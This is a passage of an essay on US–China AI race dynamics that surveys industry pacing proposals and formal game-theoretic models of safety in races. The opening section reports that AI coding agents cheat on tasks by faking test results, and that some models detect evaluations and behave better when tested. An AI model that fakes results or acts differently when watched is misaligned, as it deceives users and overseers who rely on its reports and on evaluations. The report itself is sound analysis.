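| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
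| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these American models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and Google made both a fairly honest model and the least honest one. Astra, Fable and Neon are also among the strongest models anyone can buy, so honesty on these tasks evidently does not require a weak model. But companies have a commercial reason to train cheating out, because customers who ask for working software do not want an agent that fakes the test results. The measured cheating rates may also be too low, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better, a problem that Bengio and colleagues want researchers to solve.

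### Whether a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is to gain a large lead in capability and later "cash in" part of it to make time for safety work. If the United States were six months ahead, it could spend two months on tests and still be four months ahead. With a lead of only one month, it would fall behind before finishing the same tests. On this view, someone who cares about safety should want the more careful country to be far ahead.

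The calculation works only if the time needed for safety is shorter than the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. But a year is twice the usual estimate of the American lead. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If democratic countries alone slowed down, China could catch up before the year was over.

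Amodei thinks that coordinated pacing (limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up) need not sacrifice the American lead. For a delay of a year or more, that is plausible only if China also slows down or export controls greatly slow its progress. He supports both talks with China and tight export controls, though the controls may make Chinese officials less willing to talk.

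A lead can also shrink faster than the leader intends. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. In July Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the follower can copy what the leader has learned, a leader that waits two months may lose more than two months of its lead.

Even a secure leader may never choose to use its lead to slow down for safety. Rendall and colleagues worried about this with the Trump administration. Companies' records are mixed. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it was ahead, but decided in August that it did not need to slow its training. OpenAI paused after its models had misbehaved, which suggests that it acted more out of fear of another incident than because it had a comfortable lead. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others towards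 better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A country that hurried for years to gain two months for caution could therefore leave everyone with less time overall.

### What developers will do alone and what they ask others to do

During 2026, AI developers repeatedly asked for their rivals to be cautious at the same time as them, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought caution didn't slow their progress on capability. Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted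 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei. The letter had more than 1,200 signers a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The open letter's signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and signing required no sacrifice. OpenAI backed the effort in similar terms, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in September, telling staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

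Amodei's September plan is more revealing because it separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it wanted everyone to do. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to employees' and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. But Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree together on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where joint limits might be legally difficult. He then wanted those countries' governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

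In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The company therefore voluntarily waits less than a quarter as long as its chief executive wants the law to require of every developer. The difference is a rough measure of how much more cautious Anthropic thinks it can be when its competitors have to be cautious too.

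On 30 November, OpenAI argued that a laboratory which holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

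Faster progress makes safety work more urgent, but it also means that a company that pauses alone to do that work falls further behind. If models become twice as capable every year, a company that pauses for two weeks falls about 3% behind a rival that carries on. If they become twice as capable every month, it falls about 27% behind. (The rates are invented, as before.) Amodei gave faster progress, driven by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of models, as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

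Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's promises. Altman asked for fast, shared reports of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again, which Roytburg thought undercut the industry's usual claim to be stuck in a race. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would not have paused while Anthropic carried on.

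### Objections to the call for pacing

Critics see a commercial motive in these proposals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not back Altman and Amodei either. Roytburg cites Zuckerberg's interview with NBC News, in the week of the Security Council meeting, as a sign that the American industry was divided, although some Meta employees had signed the July letter.

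Other critics want regulation but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf grants that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under a plan from the leading company. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep the leader ahead.

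Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules. But it doesn't show that safety requires no sacrifice, because rules could hurt Anthropic's smaller competitors only if they were expensive to follow. Capture also poorly explains OpenAI's pauses in August and September, when it gave up training time although no law made its rivals do the same.

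## Models in which rivals cut safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they could be more careful if their rivals were careful too. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races to work out how far competitors in that position would cut safety.

To build a formal race model, the modeller specifies who competes, what each competitor can choose and how much each values every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma are the simplest of these models. In larger models, states can choose a degree of safety instead of all or nothing, and one state can start ahead.

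A modeller can prove that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, and anyone can then change an assumption and solve the equations again to see which one matters most. But a model can't be used to find out what Washington or Beijing wants, or how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to assume these at the start and nobody has measured them. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, turned to theory because they had no easy access to data on the AI race. Allan Dafoe, who has worked on several such models, warns that "one can often generate a counter-intuitive result", so a surprising result is useful here only to the extent that its assumptions fit the two governments.

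### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a loser minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a team thinks a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

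Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then avoid disaster with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore prefers to stay behind if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

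This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. If the leader chose more safety than that, the follower would choose less and win. So the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/*e* and still win, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. Safety of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5. The follower is then indifferent, because winning with safety of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3.

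| Gap between the teams | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.4 | Safety at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so a gap of 0.5 is half of what a team could gain that way. If dropping every precaution would save a state one year, a six-month American lead is a gap of 0.5. At full enmity, the United States could then keep its safety at 0.5 without falling behind. If dropping every precaution would save only six months, the same lead would be a gap of 1, and the United States could be completely safe however much China minded losing. The time that precautions take therefore matters as much in this model as the hostility between the rivals.

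Enmity is also the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win rather than let its rival win safely. Officials who would accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind could have an enmity as low as 0.1. If Chinese officials would accept a 20% risk, the United States could use its six-month lead to be completely safe, unless dropping every precaution saved more than two and a half years.

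The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the leader is guarding against being overtaken. How safe the United States can be without risking its lead therefore depends on how much China would mind coming second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace enmity to two causes. The first is existing hostility. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is how much the winner could do to the loser. A president who promises "unchallenged" dominance gives China more reason to fear losing, and by this logic reduces how safe his own country can be without risking its lead.

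Sharing the prize has the opposite effect, making the leader more careful. Bova and colleagues extended the model so that every team promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If each team pledges half, and considers the money going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company or state that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

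The pessimistic result comes mainly from assuming that the highest score is certain to win everything, so a slight speed advantage can decide the whole contest. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models also focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although AI development need not take that form. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that countries do not race on GDP, and argues that a race needs a clearly defined end, such as one side gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

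Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies release AI too early when the first to market gains the most, but may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. China's leading developers have some of this incentive to wait, because they learn from the answers of American models.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that they therefore never face the problem of watching and coordinating with a rival. Washington and Beijing choose again every few months, and each can react to what the other did last time. The model is therefore a better guide to a final sprint, when neither side would have time to react, than to the competition of 2026.

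It is also unclear whether the teams in the formula, which uses the gap between the first and the second, are countries or companies. If they are companies, the second is probably another American company much less than six months behind the first, so the leader would have less room for safety before losing its lead than a comparison of countries would suggest. More teams also raise the risk of disaster when every team knows the others' capabilities. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

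### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 29% | 24% |

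A team that knows it is weak cuts safety, but it has less reason to do so if it does not know its own capability. If only one of the two teams is weak, the stronger and more careful team wins, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from being closely matched, whether both are strong or both are weak. At high enmity, closely matched teams both cut safety deeply. Shared knowledge helps more at low enmity, because a team that can see it is far behind stops trying to win.

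Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the rule that the highest score always wins, because research also depends on luck. In their model, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *k* is each state's score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a better score brings victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 1, a state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning, and at *m* = 10 it has an 88% chance. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

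They found that shared knowledge of capabilities raises the danger only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In their main worked example, which has an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

The difference comes from how evenly matched rivals respond to luck. If two states know they are equally capable, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning by 23 percentage points at *m* = 10, but by only 5 points at *m* = 2, where luck matters more. So as luck becomes more important, they quickly stop cutting safety. States that know only their own capabilities respond more slowly, because a weak state expects to be well behind and a small increase in the role of luck barely changes its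 chances.

Their historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they show governments hurrying, not engineers giving up safety. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when Washington learned of its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, everyone could see its progress, and the United States was close enough behind to launch its own satellite within four months.

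The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their findings. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but by the time of the first test, the team's calculations had shown this to be improbable. The Americans acted hastily in going ahead despite remaining doubts, but they did not ignore a known danger.

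The United States and China know roughly how their released models compare, because anyone can test them. If AI research still depends heavily on luck, that knowledge should make them safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about imminent human-level AI could needlessly raise the risk, and cited experts who thought such AI was decades away. Their example is less convincing now, because by late 2026 developers in both countries were working on AI that improves itself, which could make a small lead count for more. In that case, a close race might be more dangerous when both countries know where they stand.

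But when rivals can keep reacting to each other, seeing the other side's progress lets a government wait for evidence of cheating instead of cutting safety out of fear of it. Neither model includes this benefit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

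One extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is more worrying for AI. In the basic model, only the winner uses the dangerous technology. In the extension, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests. Each state benefits less from its own care, because its rival can still cause a disaster. Under full enmity, if neither state knows either side's capability and both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses half as much safety as in the basic model. The extension fits AI better, since both countries already train and use advanced models.

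### Safe and unsafe developers

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of steps. A SAFE developer moves one step at a time and pays for its precautions. An UNSAFE developer skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. A third kind starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate those who have done better rather than calculate an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread.

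The results depend on the length of the race. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income earned along the way. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but have a 60% chance of a setback. If the prize is worth 1, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast and has a 40% chance of keeping it, which is worth 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4), while the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.3 each. An unsafe developer therefore does better than a safe one against either kind of opponent, so unsafe conduct spreads, although everyone would be better off if everyone were safe.

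Han and colleagues derived two thresholds for the chance of a setback. A safe population does better than an unsafe one if the chance is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe conduct spreads only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe developer's winnings to a safe developer's, before counting speed and setbacks. In one race against each kind of opponent, an unsafe developer gets a total of one and a half prizes and a safe developer gets half a prize.

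| Chance of a setback, if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast | What spreads | What is best for developers as a group | Effect of making developers be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe conduct | Unsafe conduct | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe conduct | Safe conduct | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe conduct | Safe conduct | None |

In the middle row, the game is sometimes a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% chance of a setback, a developer does best to be safe if its opponent is safe. But it would have to be about 82% sure that its opponent will be safe before choosing safety itself, so unsafe conduct still spreads.

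In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care more about steady income, and safe behavior usually spreads on its own. It can spread even when the risk is so low that everyone would be better off working faster. In that case, Han and colleagues conclude, regulators should encourage risk-taking. A government that regulated a long race as if it were a short one could therefore make matters worse by their measure.

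The model counts only the developers' average winnings, so a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable if it comes with faster progress. The results for short races barely changed when the safe opponent shared the loss, but that is because a safe developer losing a short race has almost nothing left to lose. A government would have to count the harm to its whole population. The warning that regulation can do harm is sensible for product failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, but it is a poor guide to loss of control over AI.

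Imitation also fits companies better than governments, because Washington has very few other superpowers to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) made the model a little more realistic by giving some developers far more connections than others. Unsafe conduct became much less common, and there was less need for regulation. They suggest that rules for a few influential developers could change how everyone behaves. The leading American and Chinese companies are obvious candidates for such rules, though other developers can also copy their unsafe conduct.

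People do seem to respond to their rivals more than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. Unsafe moves advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People in the 90% group took unsafe moves about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict players' choices.

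The opponent's last move did predict unsafe moves. When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would switch to an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind matters is weaker, and reached the usual standard of statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. Players in an experiment are not heads of government, but the result is a reason to doubt that rivals will slow down simply because AI becomes more dangerous, and equally a reason to think that one side's caution could encourage the other's.

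### When relative capability is the only goal

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the bleakest account in the fewest symbols. In a short passage of a long paper about the cost of checking AI's work, they write a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

In the paper's model, ψ (psi) measures rivalry. The paper assumes that ψ is above zero and that safety slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses to improve safety loses security relative to a rival that continues. The paper concludes that both states will cut safety to the lowest workable level, and calls this result a prisoner's dilemma.

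Suppose ψ is 0.5 and careful testing lowers a state's capability from 10 to 8. If the rival tests, the state scores 4 by testing and 6 by skipping the tests. If the rival skips them, the state scores 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. Skipping scores 2 points more either way, so both states skip.

The incentive to skip the tests does not depend on ψ. A state's own testing cannot change its rival's capability, so skipping would still gain it 2 points if ψ were zero. With ψ at 0.5, both states score more when both skip the tests (5 each) than when both run them (4 each), so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's progress more than it values its own.

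The states in the model choose too little safety because their formula has no term for disaster. If skipping the tests also brought an expected loss of 3 points from accidents, each state would run them whatever the value of ψ. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. That fairly describes how Trump spoke at the United Nations in September 2026, but not everything his government did. In June it asked American developers for up to 30 days of testing, and China has made companies wait for approval before launching a chatbot. Officials who cared only about relative capability would have done neither. Both governments give safety some weight, though perhaps very little to loss of control.

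Rivals may still race even when they take the risk of disaster into account. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states weighing the gain from deploying AGI first against the catastrophe they might cause by deploying it too soon. Its main results depend on the final payoffs to the leader and the follower, so the winner's advantage is again crucial. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational, because a company that drops out gives up its chance of winning and remains exposed to a disaster caused by the others. The result may describe American AI companies better than it describes Washington and Beijing, because if either government stopped, it would remove half of the competition.

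## Models in which restraint serves each rival's own interest

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that each state does best by cutting safety, whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this premise and describes the attitude behind it as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." Models that support the premise tend to leave out disaster or treat it as no worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team at full enmity scores zero whether a rival wins or disaster occurs.

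A government that races to build superintelligence risks losing control of it, which would harm that government as well as its rival. If that harm would be worse than defeat, the government may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does too. Several models show how harmful losing control must be, and how sure each side must be that the other will hold back, before restraint makes sense.

### The Manhattan Trap

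In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of a race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. From these assumptions, they argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for any state that took part.

If the United States were about to gain such an advantage, China would have reason to attack while it still could. That danger would disappear if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States probably could not keep its project secret, because China could watch the project's power use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare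 for safety. The American lead will not last if China can steal the research, but better protection against spies would give China more reason to attack.

Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman describe a domestic danger that other models leave out. Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could stage a coup. China's leaders might have similar fears about whoever ran a Chinese project, though Katzke and Futerman discuss only American democracy.

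Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

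In another example from the same paper, restraint requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build.

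The required confidence differs so much because racing is far more dangerous in the first example, where even a state that races alone scores only 2 out of 10. The required confidence also depends on how bad defeat would be. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Suppose the American government in the second example considered Chinese dominance only half as bad as loss of control, and expected China to control what it built. It would then need to be 80% sure of China's restraint instead of 90%.

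Katzke and Futerman deliberately do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They show that people who expect a decisive advantage have strong reasons to want joint restraint, but they do not show that a little trust would be enough to achieve it.

### RAND's dividing line

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition for each kind of game. Two countries choose between normal development and accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma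 if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the winner's advantage. If *c* is larger than this gain, the game becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. So despite the study's title, they did not find that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma.

In an earlier example, careful testing lowered a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning was worth 100 points. Accelerating therefore gains a state 20 points if the loser gets nothing, but only 2 points if the loser gets 90. If the expected harm from accelerating is 5 points, the states face a prisoner's dilemma when the winner takes all and a trust dilemma when the loser gets 90.

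Their payoffs also show how much trust a country needs in the trust dilemma. It should hold back if the probability that its rival will do so is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the harm, *c*. It has to be at least 80% sure if the gain is 20 and the harm is 25, but only 40% sure if the gain is 2 and the harm is 5.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger. If instead China put the expected harm at 30 and the United States put it at 10, against a gain of 20, the United States would accelerate no matter what China did. China, seeing this, would accelerate too, so one government's fear of disaster is not enough to produce restraint.

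In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can keep both restrained even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. It works only if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries earn more when both develop normally than when both accelerate. The second condition is doubtful, because customers pay for better models. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because the countries have fewer future returns to lose.

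In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) to a series of games, and also found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how costly a loss of control has to be before a state prefers to pause. Their model has four main quantities:

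| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the leader is ahead |
| *W* | Winner's advantage: from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| *C* | Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe victory |
| σ | Uncertainty: how far the result depends on something other than capability |

Each state either pauses or races. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a pausing state that wins has none. For each state, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −2, so the drop from defeat to disaster is twice the drop from victory to defeat.

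If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Racing alone improves a state's chance of winning as much as a 0.15 shift in the gap in its favour would. Roussel and colleagues call 0.15/σ the race boost, *B*. When σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and a state that races alone against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

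*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−*B*))*Q* − 1

It pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(*B*) − 1)*Q* − 1

Both thresholds rise with *Q*, because a state has more to gain by racing when its rival will probably win. They also rise with *W*, because a higher *W* makes losing worse.

For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If *C* is 2, a state's average scores are:

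| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of winning from 1 to 0.55, so its average score is 0.45. It does better to pause if its rival pauses, and to race if its rival races. This is a trust dilemma, and a state has to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If fear of disaster is greater, with *C* at 5, it has to be only about 20% sure. Greater fear therefore makes a joint pause much easier to reach well before it makes trust unnecessary.

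Roussel and colleagues name four situations that can arise. The values of *C* that produce them depend on the gap:

| Situation | What the states do | *C* if they are equal | *C* if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
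| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a *C* of 2, the follower has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause. By racing alone it can raise that to 38%, so it takes the risk. The leader knows this but still pauses, because it keeps a 62% chance of winning and avoids causing a disaster itself. If the gap of 0.2 represents a six-month American lead, racing would save either country about four and a half months. In that case, the United States would pause while China raced.

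China could choose differently if coming second were less bad. In this example, the follower would pause too if second place were worth just over a third as much as victory. An American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could therefore make the United States safer, if China believed it, while talk of "unchallenged" dominance has the opposite effect.

A smaller prize also makes restraint easier for equal rivals. At *W* = 0.7, their thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so how much fear of disaster is enough for restraint depends partly on the disputed question of whether a lead would be decisive. Greater uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. If *W* stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

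### Weak points in the thresholds

The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to careful development than to a ban, although they call it a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize.

Suppose instead that a state that has stopped cannot win, and that both states value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. With *W* = 1, a joint halt is then stable only if *C* is above about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for equal states in the original model. Stopping alone never pays, however high *C* is. The rival wins and exposes both states to the same 15% risk, so the state that stopped has only given up its own chance of victory. Safe Harmony, in which both states pause without needing to trust each other, disappears. (Stopping alone could still pay if two racing states caused more danger than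 one, but the model does not allow for this.)

The leader would also give up more in a real halt. With a gap of 0.2, it expects 0.88 from a joint pause in the original model but would get 0.5 from a halt. At a *C* of 2, racing alone would give it 0.55, so it would race.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10% or more. Median estimates for extinction are about 5%, while researchers in an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These figures are for advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from a state that races.

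The choice of 15% has a large effect because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. At 5%, equal states face a trust dilemma when *C* is between about 2.9 and 5.2. At 30%, they face one when *C* is between about 0.6 and 21. A greater risk makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it also makes a lone pause harder to justify, because in this model the racing rival gets further ahead.

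The states in the model also choose only once. Washington could actually pause for a month, see what China did, and then decide whether to extend the pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of getting ahead. They note that governments are not single decision-makers, and that an American president facing an election may care more about the next few months than about the country's long-term interest.

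They argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would raise *C*. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain the following month, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. They conclude that the danger has become "a mainstream political and institutional priority".

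The paper appeared in May 2026 but leaves out the fall in American official concern in 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order. That concern partly returned in 2026, mainly over cyberattacks. The paper also has very little evidence about China, whose view of the danger matters most if it is the follower deciding whether to gamble. Even a complete record would show only whether concern was rising or falling, not whether either government's *C* was nearer to 1 or to 10.

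### Waiting for safety to catch up

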